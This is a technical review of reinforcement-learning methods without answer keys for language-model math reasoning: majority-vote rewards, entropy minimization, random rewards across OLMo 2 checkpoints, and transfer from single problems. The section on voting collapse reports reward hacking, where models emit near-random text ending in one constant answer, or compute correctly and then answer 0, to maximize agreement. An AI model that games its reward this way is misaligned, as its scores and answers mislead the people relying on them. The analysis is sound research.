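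| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% → 23.3% | 34.8% → 56.6% | 60.5% → 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% |
| Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.0% → 13.3% | 19.4% → 31.3% | 43.9% → 61.6% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8% → 0.0% | 15.4% → 24.8% | 40.8% → 51.0% |

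A majority vote is a good substitute for an answer key when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, even if it falls short of an absolute majority. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and scatters the rest over many wrong answers, a vote over 64 samples will almost always pick the right one. But if one wrong answer has a 40% share, more samples make the vote more likely to pick that wrong answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two sources of error, chance variation and bias. More samples reduce the chance variation, but a model generally can't detect a biased majority without outside information.

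On AIME 2024, only 37% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct. This is because when the majority-vote label is wrong, most wrong responses don't match it and so correctly get a reward of 0, which Zuo and colleagues call a "Lucky Hit". The base model's most common answer made up only 16.6% of its responses on average, so few responses matched a wrong label.

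The model can learn less from these rewards than the 92% suggests. Only 12.9% of its answers were right, so a checker that rejected everything would have been about 87% accurate, yet the model would have learned nothing from it. GRPO also gives the largest advantages to responses with rare rewards. If one sixth of the responses in a group match a wrong label, each of them gets an advantage of about +2.2, while every other response, including any correct one, gets about −0.45. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) also warns that voting can amplify noise when consensus is weak.

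After training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 40.2% on AIME 2024, close to the 37% of labels that were right at the start. On that exam, training may mostly have made the model give its most common answer every time. On AMC, however, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score rose more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial votes.

Part of the gain seems to come from the model learning to finish its answers. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the easiest MATH-500 problems, its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, and its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%. Before training, the model wrote longer responses to the easiest problems than to the hardest, which is consistent with endless repetition but not with extra effort on difficult problems. Accuracy on the hardest problems rose less, from 22.3% to 39.2%.

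The size of these gains also depends on the starting score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 36.7 points on MATH-500, but the gain would be about 19 points if measured from the 64.3% that Hochlehnert and colleagues found for the untrained model. The model had also memorized many of the problems in MATH-500 and AIME 2024, and a majority vote can select a remembered answer as easily as a calculated one.

When Shao and colleagues independently ran TTRL on ten models for 100 steps, the Qwen models improved strongly, but the others often gained nothing. By contrast, Zuo and colleagues reported gains of 10 to 18 points on MATH-500 for the Llama and Mistral models in the table. Differences in setup may explain the conflict, since Zuo's team also found that a poor choice of sampling temperature or batch size could make training fail.

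It is also unclear how far the Llama and Mistral gains extend beyond the training problems, because Zuo's team tested transfer between benchmarks only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training that model on one benchmark raised its scores on the others, so it had learned more than the answers to particular prompts.

### How voting collapses

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, applied the same kind of reward to much larger training sets. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 responses per problem and tested it on AMC and two years of AIME. When they trained on the MATH training set or on older AIME problems, voting at first worked about as well as correct labels. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, test accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with correct labels kept improving. The same happened on MATH after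 more than two passes through the data.

During the collapse, the model's reward suddenly rose. Its responses had turned into nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. This is an optimal solution to the task that the reward defines. With many samples, the average reward on a prompt x is approximately

$$\max_a\,p_\theta(a\mid x),$$

where p_θ(a | x) is the probability that a response ends in answer a. The reward reaches its maximum of 1 whenever all the responses agree, and a constant answer guarantees agreement on every problem.

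*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on a single prompt, a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely response to 1, whether or not that response is right. This alone does not explain why the model collapses to the same answer on thousands of different problems. If the model were a lookup table with a separate entry for each problem, each problem would settle on its own most likely answer, and accuracy would end near that of the initial votes. One answer can spread across problems only because they share weights, so the collapse is an extreme case of a general habit replacing responses to particular prompts.

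Rahman and colleagues found a case in which a model could still do the calculations, but training had taught it to ignore the results. After 846 steps of training on science questions with majority votes as rewards, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about a spinning wheel, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed and again answered 0. All the responses gave the same answer, so each earned the full reward.

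Small training sets seem to prevent this failure. In Shafayat's experiment on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model soon gave the same answer to a given problem nearly every time, but accuracy stayed high. The team attributes this to learning stopping once all the responses to each problem agree, because the advantages are then zero. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the model's responses still differ, so training continues to push it toward giving the same answer to every problem.

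Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Stopping early, based on a small set of problems with known answers, preserved most of the gain. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test.
- Fixing the labels before training made it much more stable and gave similar accuracy. A constant answer then earns little, because the fixed labels differ from problem to problem. Shao and colleagues also fixed their majority-vote labels in advance, which may be why their 300-step runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not collapse.
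- Training on the easiest third of DAPO delayed the collapse beyond three passes through the data. The model did about as well as with correct labels on the full set.

The collapse occurs in more than one model. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines under majority voting for Qwen2.5-3B and two Qwen3 base models. *Checking the Checkers* describes one run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

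Average scores can also hide damage before a collapse. In another study from the survey, pass@1 stayed level or rose, but across three models, training removed the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and added only 0.7%. A little outside information helps considerably. When one team accepted a majority answer only if a formal proof confirmed it, its three models did about as well as with correct labels. In one comparison, the average over nine benchmarks was 35.40 with the proofs and 35.56 with correct labels.

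### Confidence as the only signal

Entropy minimization trains a model to be more certain of each token it writes, without using an answer key or a majority vote. The idea is that right answers usually come with more confidence than wrong ones. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, credit Agarwal and colleagues with the first study of the method for training language models after pretraining. That study, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (2025), was among the seven papers whose starting scores Chandak, Goel and Prabhu questioned.

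Gao's team reduced the training data to one prompt. The model writes a response, and training minimizes the average entropy of its next-token distributions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{EM}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H_t,\qquad H_t=-\sum_v p_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\log p_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where T is the length of the response, v runs over all possible tokens, and y_{<t} is the response so far. If p_v is the probability of token v, one step of gradient descent changes its logit in proportion to

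$$p_v\,(\log p_v+H_t).$$

The change is positive for tokens that are less surprising than average and negative for the rest. If two possible tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30%, the more likely one becomes even more likely, whether or not it leads to the right answer, because the loss depends only on the model's token probabilities.

Gao and colleagues looked for a prompt that the model solves on some attempts but not others, and chose the wind problem. They used an answer key to select the problem but not to train the model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for only 10 steps, with 64 responses per step.

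| Model | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after | AMC before | AMC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 53.0% | 78.8% | 44.1% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 67.4% | 40.3% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.0% | 76.4% | 51.9% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0% | 42.6% | 25.6% | 37.8% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.8% | 73.0% | 55.3% | 45.9% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored as high on MATH-500 as it had after about a thousand steps of RLVR on the same problem. It scored only 68.0% when trained on more prompts. The method lowered the scores of SimpleRL-Zoo, a model already trained with reinforcement learning, on both tests.

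These are peak scores from a very unstable method, and a typical run would not reach 78.8%. With identical settings, average math scores differed by as much as a factor of two between random seeds. The team favored a sampling temperature of 0.5 partly because scores varied more at that setting, which gave more chances of a high peak. They trained 13,440 models and based their general conclusions on at least 16 seeds per setting.

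### Why raising and lowering entropy can both help

Wang and colleagues had also improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by about 6 points on MATH-500 with the opposite loss, which raises entropy. Since lowering and raising entropy both helped, accuracy does not seem to simply rise or fall with entropy.

Raising and lowering entropy can both help if the untrained model has faults that either change disrupts. Raising entropy may stop the model from repeating itself endlessly. Lowering it makes the model less likely to pick an improbable token that introduces an error into a sound solution, and may also reinforce a good habit such as code reasoning. Neither team tested these explanations directly. The poor results on SimpleRL-Zoo fit them, because earlier reinforcement learning had probably removed most of the faults.

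The two gains are hard to compare because the teams used different learning rates. Both also reported scores from favorable training steps, so even a short-lived rise counts as a success.

Neither gain lasts if training continues. Accuracy soon fell to zero in Wang's entropy-raising runs. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, average math scores peaked around step 10 and then declined, even though the loss kept falling. They called this overconfidence and concluded that entropy minimization reshapes a model's existing output distribution and is not really a way of learning. For the same reason, reinforcement learning after entropy minimization improved the model further, while entropy minimization after reinforcement learning steadily made it worse.

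Longer experiments with other confidence rewards had similar outcomes. *Checking the Checkers* describes one study in which a reward for the model's certainty remained stable for 150 steps, and two others in which the same kind of reward collapsed in longer runs. One of those two, by He and colleagues, used large training sets to test several rewards that models generate for themselves. All the rewards at first strengthened the model's existing preferences but eventually collapsed, within roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings.

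## September 2026: random rewards tested along a model's pretraining

The 2025 studies of random rewards compared finished models, which differ in data, size and design all at once. Mao and colleagues compared versions of the same model saved at different points in its pretraining. They found that random rewards had almost no effect on most of these versions, but sometimes produced gains of more than 60 points in those saved near the end.

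### The checkpoints and the problems

The Allen Institute for AI has published checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B from many points in its training. Pretraining covered 3,896 billion tokens, mostly web text. The next stage, called mid-training, used 50 billion tokens of selected text, including grade-school math problems. Mao and colleagues tested 25 checkpoints from pretraining and 12 from mid-training.

They generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems from templates, using 800 for training and 200 for testing. In one problem, Victor buys 3 pages at $8 each, pays $84 and gets change. The problems were new, so memorized answers can't explain a gain on them, although the later checkpoints had seen many problems of the same type.

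Each run lasted 500 steps. In each step, the model wrote four rollouts for one problem, and GRPO made one update. Training used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and adjusts only small added matrices. The random reward was a fair coin toss. Each checkpoint had four runs with correct rewards and eight with random ones, for 444 runs in all.

### Three stages

The table shows six of the checkpoints. Gains are averages over runs, in percentage points.

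| Tokens seen (billions) | Score before | Mean gain, correct rewards | Best run, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards | Best run, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.5% | 0.4 | 2.0% | 0.5 | 2.0% |
| 462 | 3.5% | 1.8 | 8.5% | −0.5 | 4.5% |
| 839 | 3.5% | 27.6 | 55.0% | −0.5 | 4.0% |
| 3,896 (end of pretraining) | 2.5% | 79.5 | 90.5% | 4.3 | 13.0% |
| 5 of mid-training | 13.5% | 85.9 | 100.0% | 26.8 | 77.5% |
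| 50 of mid-training | 20.5% | 78.9 | 100.0% | −6.7 | 23.5% |

Mao and colleagues divide this development into three stages. Early checkpoints are "dormant" and gain little even from correct rewards. Later ones are "receptive" and gain only from correct rewards. In mid-training the model becomes "autodidactic", or self-taught, meaning that random rewards can also produce large gains.

Checkpoints with the same test score can respond very differently to further training. The checkpoints at 462 and 839 billion tokens both started at 3.5%, but training with the same correct rewards brought the earlier one to at most 8.5% and the later one to as much as 55.0%. The test score is based only on the answer a model produces when it always picks the most probable next token. GRPO learns from sampled answers, and the later checkpoint may have sampled right answers more often. With four runs per checkpoint,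 chance is also hard to rule out.

Random rewards sometimes produced large gains in mid-training, but never reliably. The mean gain exceeded 10 points at only three of the 12 checkpoints, and the average score fell at four. Across all checkpoints in each stage, the mean gain calculated from the published scores was 1.3 points in pretraining and 3.7 in mid-training.

The spread between runs changed much more than the average did. None of the 200 random-reward runs from pretraining checkpoints ended at 50% or higher, but 15 of the 96 from mid-training checkpoints did. Another 20 mid-training runs reached 50% and then fell back below it, so random updates can both produce a gain and undo it.

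Results from the last mid-training checkpoint are consistent with the experiments by Shao and colleagues, in which random rewards failed on OLMo 2. Mao and colleagues increased the number of random-reward runs from this checkpoint from eight to 32. Only three of the 32 gained more than 10 points, and 15 ended at 5% or lower.

The high scores did not come from learning the requested format, which puts the final answer on a separate line after a row of hash signs. When a strict scorer required that line, all 15 successful runs fell below 50%, and 11 scored zero, because they gave the right number in some other form.

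### Two checkpoints, identical rollouts

Chen and colleagues had argued that random rewards work better for stronger models because more of their rollouts are correct, so fewer wrong answers get rewarded. If so, two models trained on the same rollouts, with the same random reward for each, should respond similarly.

Mao and colleagues tested this with the last pretraining checkpoint and the one after 5 billion tokens of mid-training. Each wrote a set of rollouts, and both then trained on each set. The four combinations had 16 runs each. Within a set, both learners received exactly the same responses and rewards, and their added matrices started from the same values. For each group of four rollouts, training minimized

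$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{4}A_i\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\sum_{i=1}^{4}|y_i|},$$

where A_i is the advantage of rollout i. This loss has no clipping and no KL penalty.

| Rollouts written by | Learner | Score before | Mean gain (points) | Best final score | Runs gaining over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% | 0 of 16 |
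| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% | 3 of 16 |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% | 2 of 16 |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% | 6 of 16 |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more than the other learner from both sets of rollouts. Rollout quality can't explain this difference, because the coin flips rewarded the same wrong answers and left the same right ones unrewarded for both learners. Clipping can't explain it either. Rollout quality may still matter, since the mid-training checkpoint gained more from its own rollouts than from the other set.

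The evidence that the two learners differ in how much they change is stronger than the evidence that they differ in how much they improve. With the mid-training rollouts, the gap between their mean gains was 10.7 points (95% interval 3.3 to 19.0). With the pretraining rollouts, it was 3.9 points, and the interval (−5.1 to 14.8) includes zero. Only one of the team's six planned statistical tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing. That test used the pretraining rollouts and compared the size of the changes, whether up or down, which averaged 13.6 points for the mid-training checkpoint and 1.8 for the other. The setup differs from the one Chen and colleagues analyzed, in which a model keeps generating new rollouts as it trains.

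Scoring further complicates the comparison. If the main scorer finds no clearly marked answer, it takes the last number in the response. Some checkpoints solve the problem and then write a new one, so that number may come from the wrong problem. Mao and colleagues therefore scored the responses a second time, using only the text before the new problem.

| Learner | Before | After, pretraining rollouts | After, mid-training rollouts |
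|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | 41.5% | 28.8% | 21.2% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | 14.5% | 38.4% | 39.3% |

By this measure, the pretraining checkpoint was much better than the other model before training. Random rewards made it worse and improved the weaker model, the opposite of what an explanation based on current accuracy predicts. The result fits random drift better, since drift tends to help models that start in a bad state and harm the rest. However, the team had not validated this second scorer and planned no tests with it.

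The rescoring also affects how to interpret the "receptive" stage. If the last pretraining checkpoint could already solve about 40% of the problems, roughly half of its 79.5-point gain from correct rewards may have come from learning to stop after the answer. The two checkpoints that both scored 3.5% could also differ in how many problems they could already solve.

A calculation in the paper's appendix helps explain why the same coin tosses can affect two models differently. For a plain, unclipped gradient ĝ computed from a model's own rollouts, the average under a coin-toss reward is zero, but the covariance is

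$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g\mid\theta,x)=\frac{1-2^{1-G}}{G}\,F(\theta;x).$$

G is the number of rollouts in a group. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small change to the weights in each direction would alter the model's responses to prompt x. The coin and the group size determine only the fraction, while the model and the prompt determine F and therefore the directions in which random updates tend to move the weights.

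### Prompts made of random tokens

To test the role of the prompt, Mao and colleagues trained the last mid-training checkpoint with random rewards on five kinds of prompt. Four kept the usual instruction to solve the math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on the last line. The fifth contained only random tokens. They always tested the model on the same 200 arithmetic problems, with the instruction included. Before this training, it scored about 20.5%.

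| Training prompts | Runs | Mean final score | Best final score | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and arithmetic problem | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Instruction and problem with its words shuffled | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Instruction and unrelated exam question | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Instruction and random tokens | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
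| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

One run on random tokens with the instruction kept rose from 20.5% to 68.5%, although its training prompts contained no problem to solve. No run without the instruction scored above 23% at any test. The best run overall trained on unrelated exam questions with no digits.

Keeping the instruction did not help on average, as the mean score with the instruction and random tokens fell by 3 points. But the instruction clearly made the changes in score larger. With it, 16 of 32 runs moved by more than 10 points in either direction, compared with none of 32 without it, and this difference easily passed the correction for multiple testing. Four runs with the instruction made large gains, compared with none without it, but that difference could be due to chance.

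In the runs without the instruction, the part of the LoRA weights that the team measured moved slightly further on average than in the runs with it, but these changes hardly affected how the model answered arithmetic problems. In terms of the drift formula, this is probably because the random tokens had nothing in common with the test problems, whereas the instruction appeared in both the training and test prompts. This suggests that training changed how the model responds to a request to solve a math problem, whatever the problem.

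The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the instruction, because the prompts without it also lacked the labels "Question" and "Answer", and the team had removed digits and words such as "solve" from their random tokens.

Two other models showed a similar contrast in eight runs per condition, although neither result was significant after the correction. Qwen2.5-7B started at about 44%. With the instruction and random tokens, its runs ended between 0% and 91.5%, while without the instruction they stayed between 43% and 51%. With the instruction, one Llama 3.1-8B run rose from 25.5% to 64%, but the average across runs fell to 16.6%.

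Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, also found that the effect of random rewards depends on the prompts. With random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when they trained it on 100 math problems. When they trained it on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, it improved little on MATH and got worse on AMC. They suggest that random rewards on a narrow set of prompts reinforce answers the model already favors, while random rewards on a broad set reinforce all kinds of arbitrary behavior. The chatbot set was also 100 times larger, which may have contributed to the difference.

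### Reachability

Mao and colleagues use these experiments to define reachability, the best average performance that training can get from a given model under stated limits:

$$\mathrm{Reach}_B(\theta_0)=\sup_{\mathcal{A}\in\mathfrak{A}}\;\mathbb{E}_U\big[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0;U))\big].$$

Here θ₀ is the starting model, B is the training budget, and 𝔄 is the set of allowed training procedures. Procedure 𝒜 produces the model 𝒜_B(θ₀; U) within the budget, where U stands for the random events during training, and J is the test score. The formula averages each procedure's score over those random events, then takes the highest average (sup, for supremum).

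The paper studies what a model can reach without being told which answers are right, so it allows only procedures that never use that information. Random-reward training is one such procedure, so its mean gain is a lower bound on the best that these procedures could achieve. The bound is informative after 5 billion tokens of mid-training, where the mean gain is 26.8 points. At the last checkpoint, the mean gain is negative and the bound is uninformative, since leaving the model untrained would do better.

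The claim that a random reward carries no information about correctness may seem obvious, but Mao and colleagues prove a stronger version that covers the whole course of training. Imagine two runs with different answer keys but the same starting weights, prompts, sampling noise and coin tosses. In the first step, both runs produce the same rollouts, because nothing that affects them differs. The coin assigns the same rewards, so the update is the same too. The second step then starts from identical weights, and the argument repeats for every later step. Replacing the answer key with any other, even one in which every answer is wrong, would leave the trained model unchanged. In the notation of information theory,

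$$I(R_t;\,C_t\mid H_t,X_t)=0,$$

where R_t is the reward at step t, C_t is whether the response is correct, H_t is the history of the run, and X_t is the prompt. I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another.

The proof covers the reward but not every decision by the researchers. Their choice of learning rate was guided by an earlier set of 1,224 runs that they had scored for correctness. The proof also does not establish that the model had the full ability before training, because the model could still learn from the prompts and its own responses.

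### Choosing the best run

Reachability is an average over runs, but many of the paper's graphs show the best run at each checkpoint. Finding the best run requires checking answers, so selecting it adds information about correctness that the random rewards lack. Mao and colleagues prove that choosing one of N runs adds at most log₂ N bits of such information, which is 3 bits for 8 runs and 5 bits for 32.

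Choosing the best of eight runs provides only three bits of information, far too few to convey the answers to 200 problems, but it can make a large difference to the reported score. After 9 billion tokens of mid-training, the eight random-reward runs ended at 0%, 0%, 0%, 12.5%, 15.5%, 20%, 55% and 78%. Their average was only 3.6 points above the starting score, while the best run was 59 points above it, so nearly all of the best run's apparent gain comes from selecting it. The 26.8-point mean gain at 5 billion tokens does not depend on choosing a run, although it is the largest of 12 such averages.

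Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, turned this kind of selection into a training method. They added random noise to a model's weights thousands of times, kept the 50 versions that did best on training problems, and let those versions vote on each test answer. With equal training computation, the method mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO, although models trained with those two usually gave only one answer per question. A single selected version did much worse than the vote. On the GSM8K test, noise and voting corrected the format of 19.0% of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's answers and the content of another 12.3%.

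Gan and Isola also found support for the idea that some models start in a dip. In their measurements, small Qwen2.5 models were near a local peak of accuracy, so most random changes made them worse. Larger ones were in a dip, surrounded by better versions. On some tasks, most random changes raised accuracy even without any selection, and they suggest that this partly explains the gains from random rewards. But these were not general improvements, because a change that helped with one task often hurt others.

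### Other tasks and models

A model reaches the stages at different times for different tasks, so a stage describes its response to training on a particular task. After 462 billion tokens of pretraining, correct rewards brought OLMo 2 to only 8.5% on arithmetic but to 97.5% on questions about invented people and cities, with the facts supplied in the prompt. On programming problems, large gains from correct and random rewards first appeared together, in mid-training.

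When correct rewards start to work also depends on the pretraining text. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a model with one billion parameters on text rich in mathematics. After only 4 billion tokens, correct rewards raised its GSM8K score from about 2% to 18%, not counting some runs that failed to improve. OLMo 2, with seven times as many parameters, gained almost nothing from correct rewards after 34 billion tokens of more general text. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar early stage in chess, where weakly pretrained models made only limited gains from reinforcement learning.

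In a later model, OLMo 3, random rewards produced large gains only toward the end of mid-training. At that stage, four of eight runs on the arithmetic problems gained more than 10 points, and the average rose from 30.0% to 47.7%. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, had found no gains from random rewards on its benchmarks and took this as a sign that the training data did not contain the test problems. The arithmetic result makes that test less conclusive, because the task or the model's stage of training may instead explain a lack of gains.

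### Evidence from supervised training

Mao and colleagues looked for the same stages in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written solutions. In one version, they masked every number in the problems and solutions, leaving only the wording and the order of the steps. Training on full solutions began to work at earlier checkpoints, and training on masked ones was most effective at later checkpoints. This order resembles the one for correct and random rewards, and clipping and group averages can't explain it here because supervised training doesn't use them. The comparison is only qualitative, because the team recovered the scores from an old graph and had no results for individual runs.

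Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, provide broader evidence that training can put existing abilities to use. They froze each model and learned one vector per layer to add to the model's activations. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, as much as LoRA did. Because the vectors were the same for every input, any difference between the answers to two questions had to come from the frozen model, so they concluded that it already had the necessary abilities.

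The study used correct answers in training, so it does not directly test random rewards. A constant vector can also teach a model something new. In the same study, it worked as well as LoRA for teaching an arbitrary letter cipher and word table, which the models could not have learned in pretraining.

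## What training on one prompt changes on other prompts

Random rewards changed OLMo 2's arithmetic scores much more when the training prompts contained the same instruction as the test prompts. The effects that carry over from one prompt to another therefore seem to depend on what the prompts have in common. Two math problems can have the same instruction and answer format, benefit from the same habits that help a model finish a solution, and sometimes require the same mathematics.

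There are three ways to read the gains from training on one problem, and each makes different predictions:

- **A response.** The model learns what to write for the training prompt. Other prompts should change little, except for those that closely resemble it.
- **A disposition.** Training shifts a tendency that shows across many prompts, such as a format, a reasoning style or a level of confidence. Scores should move on unrelated prompts too, and they may fall on tests that the tendency doesn't suit.
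- **A skill.** The model becomes able to do something it could not do before. It should solve problems that it had failed in a large number of earlier attempts.

One run can produce more than one of these changes. By the end of training on the wind problem, the model wrote gibberish in reply to that problem but normal solutions to others, so the run had produced both a change limited to one prompt and a wider one. A general shift can also improve results on only some prompts. If training makes a model more likely to state memorized answers, the tendency is general, but it helps only on problems whose answers the model has memorized. Uneven gains therefore do not rule out a disposition.

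### Gains in every subject

The next table shows how Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored on each of the seven subjects in MATH-500 after Wang and colleagues trained it on a single problem from algebra (the wind problem), geometry (the circle problem) or number theory (the problem about integers modulo 43).

| Test subject | Questions | Untrained | Algebra problem | Geometry problem | Number theory problem | Full pool |
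|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 124 | 37.1% | 88.7% | 89.5% | 75.8% | 91.9% |
| Counting and probability | 38 | 31.6% | 63.2% | 65.8% | 65.8% | 68.4% |
| Geometry | 41 | 39.0% | 56.1% | 63.4% | 56.1% | 58.5% |
| Intermediate algebra | 97 | 43.3% | 62.9% | 55.7% | 50.5% | 57.7% |
| Number theory | 62 | 24.2% | 79.0% | 83.9% | 66.1% | 85.5% |
| Prealgebra | 82 | 36.6% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 73.2% | 79.3% |
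| Precalculus | 56 | 33.9% | 64.3% | 66.1% | 50.0% | 67.9% |

The team tried 14 problems in all. Training on any one of the 12 that regularly earned rewards raised the score in all seven subjects. Training on either of the two that almost never earned a reward lowered the score in intermediate algebra, by 2 points for one and 11 for the other.

Training on a subject gave no clear advantage in that subject. Four of the 12 problems came from number theory, and training on one of them gave an average number theory score of 68%, compared with 74% for the other eight. Those four also led to lower overall scores, but even accounting for that, they gave no advantage in number theory. Wang and colleagues concluded that a problem's subject does not predict where the gains will appear.

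These results are strong evidence against the first reading and the idea that the model learned a technique from one branch of mathematics. They are consistent with a shift in disposition but don't show which disposition changed, since repairing the answer format would also raise scores in every subject.

Training on only the last step of the wind problem, the cube root of 2048, did little better than a format reward. The full problem led this short version by 5.8 points on AIME 2024 and 6.6 on Minerva Math, which helps to separate the effect of format from other effects. The gap suggests that the model did not mainly need practice at the cube root, even though it found that step hardest. The kind of reasoning that a problem draws out during training probably affects what carries over to other prompts, but this comparison uses only one run of each version.

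Wang and colleagues also tested the trained models on the easy and hard parts of ARC, whose science questions usually have four options.

| Training set | Problems | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 48.0% | 30.2% |
| Wind problem | 1 | 52.0% | 32.2% |
| Circle problem | 1 | 55.8% | 33.4% |
| Full pool | 1,209 | 42.2% | 29.9% |
| MATH training set | 7,500 | 51.6% | 32.8% |

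Training on the circle problem raised the ARC-Easy score by 7.8 points, and training on the full pool lowered it by 5.8. The test has about 2,400 questions, so both changes are too large to be explained by which questions it happened to include. The differences on ARC-Challenge are small enough to be mostly chance. Training on the 7,500 problems of the MATH set did about as well as training on the wind problem, so the number of training problems doesn't explain the pattern.

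Part of the transfer to science may come from the model learning to give its answer in a form the grader can extract, since a circle problem is unlikely to teach it any science. Before training, the model scored 30.2%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. In Lyu's study of answer extraction, most of the gain measured on ARC-Challenge for another Qwen model came from where the model put its answer.

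### One problem and other disciplines

*One Sample to Rule Them All* tested for transfer beyond mathematics by training Qwen2.5-7B on one problem at a time for 140 steps and evaluating it on subjects from physics to law. The most successful problem was a synthetic one about how many photons of a given wavelength it takes to break all the hydrogen bonds between the two strands of a DNA fragment with 11 base pairs.

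The answer key for this problem is 2, which appears to be wrong, like the key for the wind problem. The fragment has 30 bonds, which need 9.963 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules in total. One photon supplies 4.970 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so two fall short by about 0.2% and the minimum is three. A model earns the reward by doing all the steps correctly and then rounding to the nearest whole number instead of rounding up.

The main results include scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. The team sampled 100 questions per subject for most comparisons and ran a few models on the full test.

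| Training set | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro, sample | MMLU-Pro, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 4.7% | 30.3% |
| MATH training set | 73.6% | 22.5% | 31.7% |
| DNA problem | 71.4% | 38.4% | 37.6% |
| Prealgebra problem | 71.2% | 35.0% | 33.4% |
| Geometry problem | 26.6% | 33.1% | Not reported |
| Wind problem | Not reported | Not reported | 29.7% |

Training on the DNA problem seems to add almost 34 points on the sample, but it adds 7.3 on the full test. The trained model scored about the same on both, so the gains differ almost entirely because the untrained model scored lower on the sample. Its score there was 4.7%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten options, which suggests that it often gave no readable answer. The smaller gain is therefore the better estimate of what training added. Training on the wind problem added nothing on the full test, so a problem that helps greatly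 in mathematics may not help elsewhere.

The training prompt may explain some of the transfer. It included instructions to put the final answer in a box and, for multiple-choice questions, to box the letter of the chosen option, although the training problems were not multiple choice. A model that learns to follow such instructions on one problem could also follow them on others, which would match the result on OLMo 2.

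The team also changed the DNA problem to see which part mattered. Training on the original brought the average score across eight subject areas to 30.8%. Replacing the biology and chemistry with abstract symbols gave 29.4%, and supplying the intermediate results gave 26.6%. Using the MATH training set instead gave 19.5%. Most of the advantage over MATH remained without the science, so the problem can't have worked mainly by teaching biology or chemistry.

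Training on the geometry problem, which was not the circle problem, halved the MATH-500 score and left the model unable to solve any AIME question. Yet the model scored 55.1% in biology, the highest in the comparison, and also scored highest on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Learning a mathematical skill or a response to one geometry problem would not explain these results. A general habit that suits multiple-choice questions but ruins longer calculations would explain them, although the study did not identify one.

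Something similar happened with OctoThinker-8B, a Llama model with extra training on long reasoning texts. Training on the DNA problem raised its MMLU-Pro score from 0.4% to 33.0%, but its MATH-500 score only from 8.6% to 14.0%. Training on the MATH training set raised its MATH-500 score to 73.0%. A score of 0.4% on a multiple-choice test indicates that the model's answers were unreadable, not that it lacked knowledge. Training on one problem seems to have made the answers readable, but the larger gain in mathematics required many more problems.

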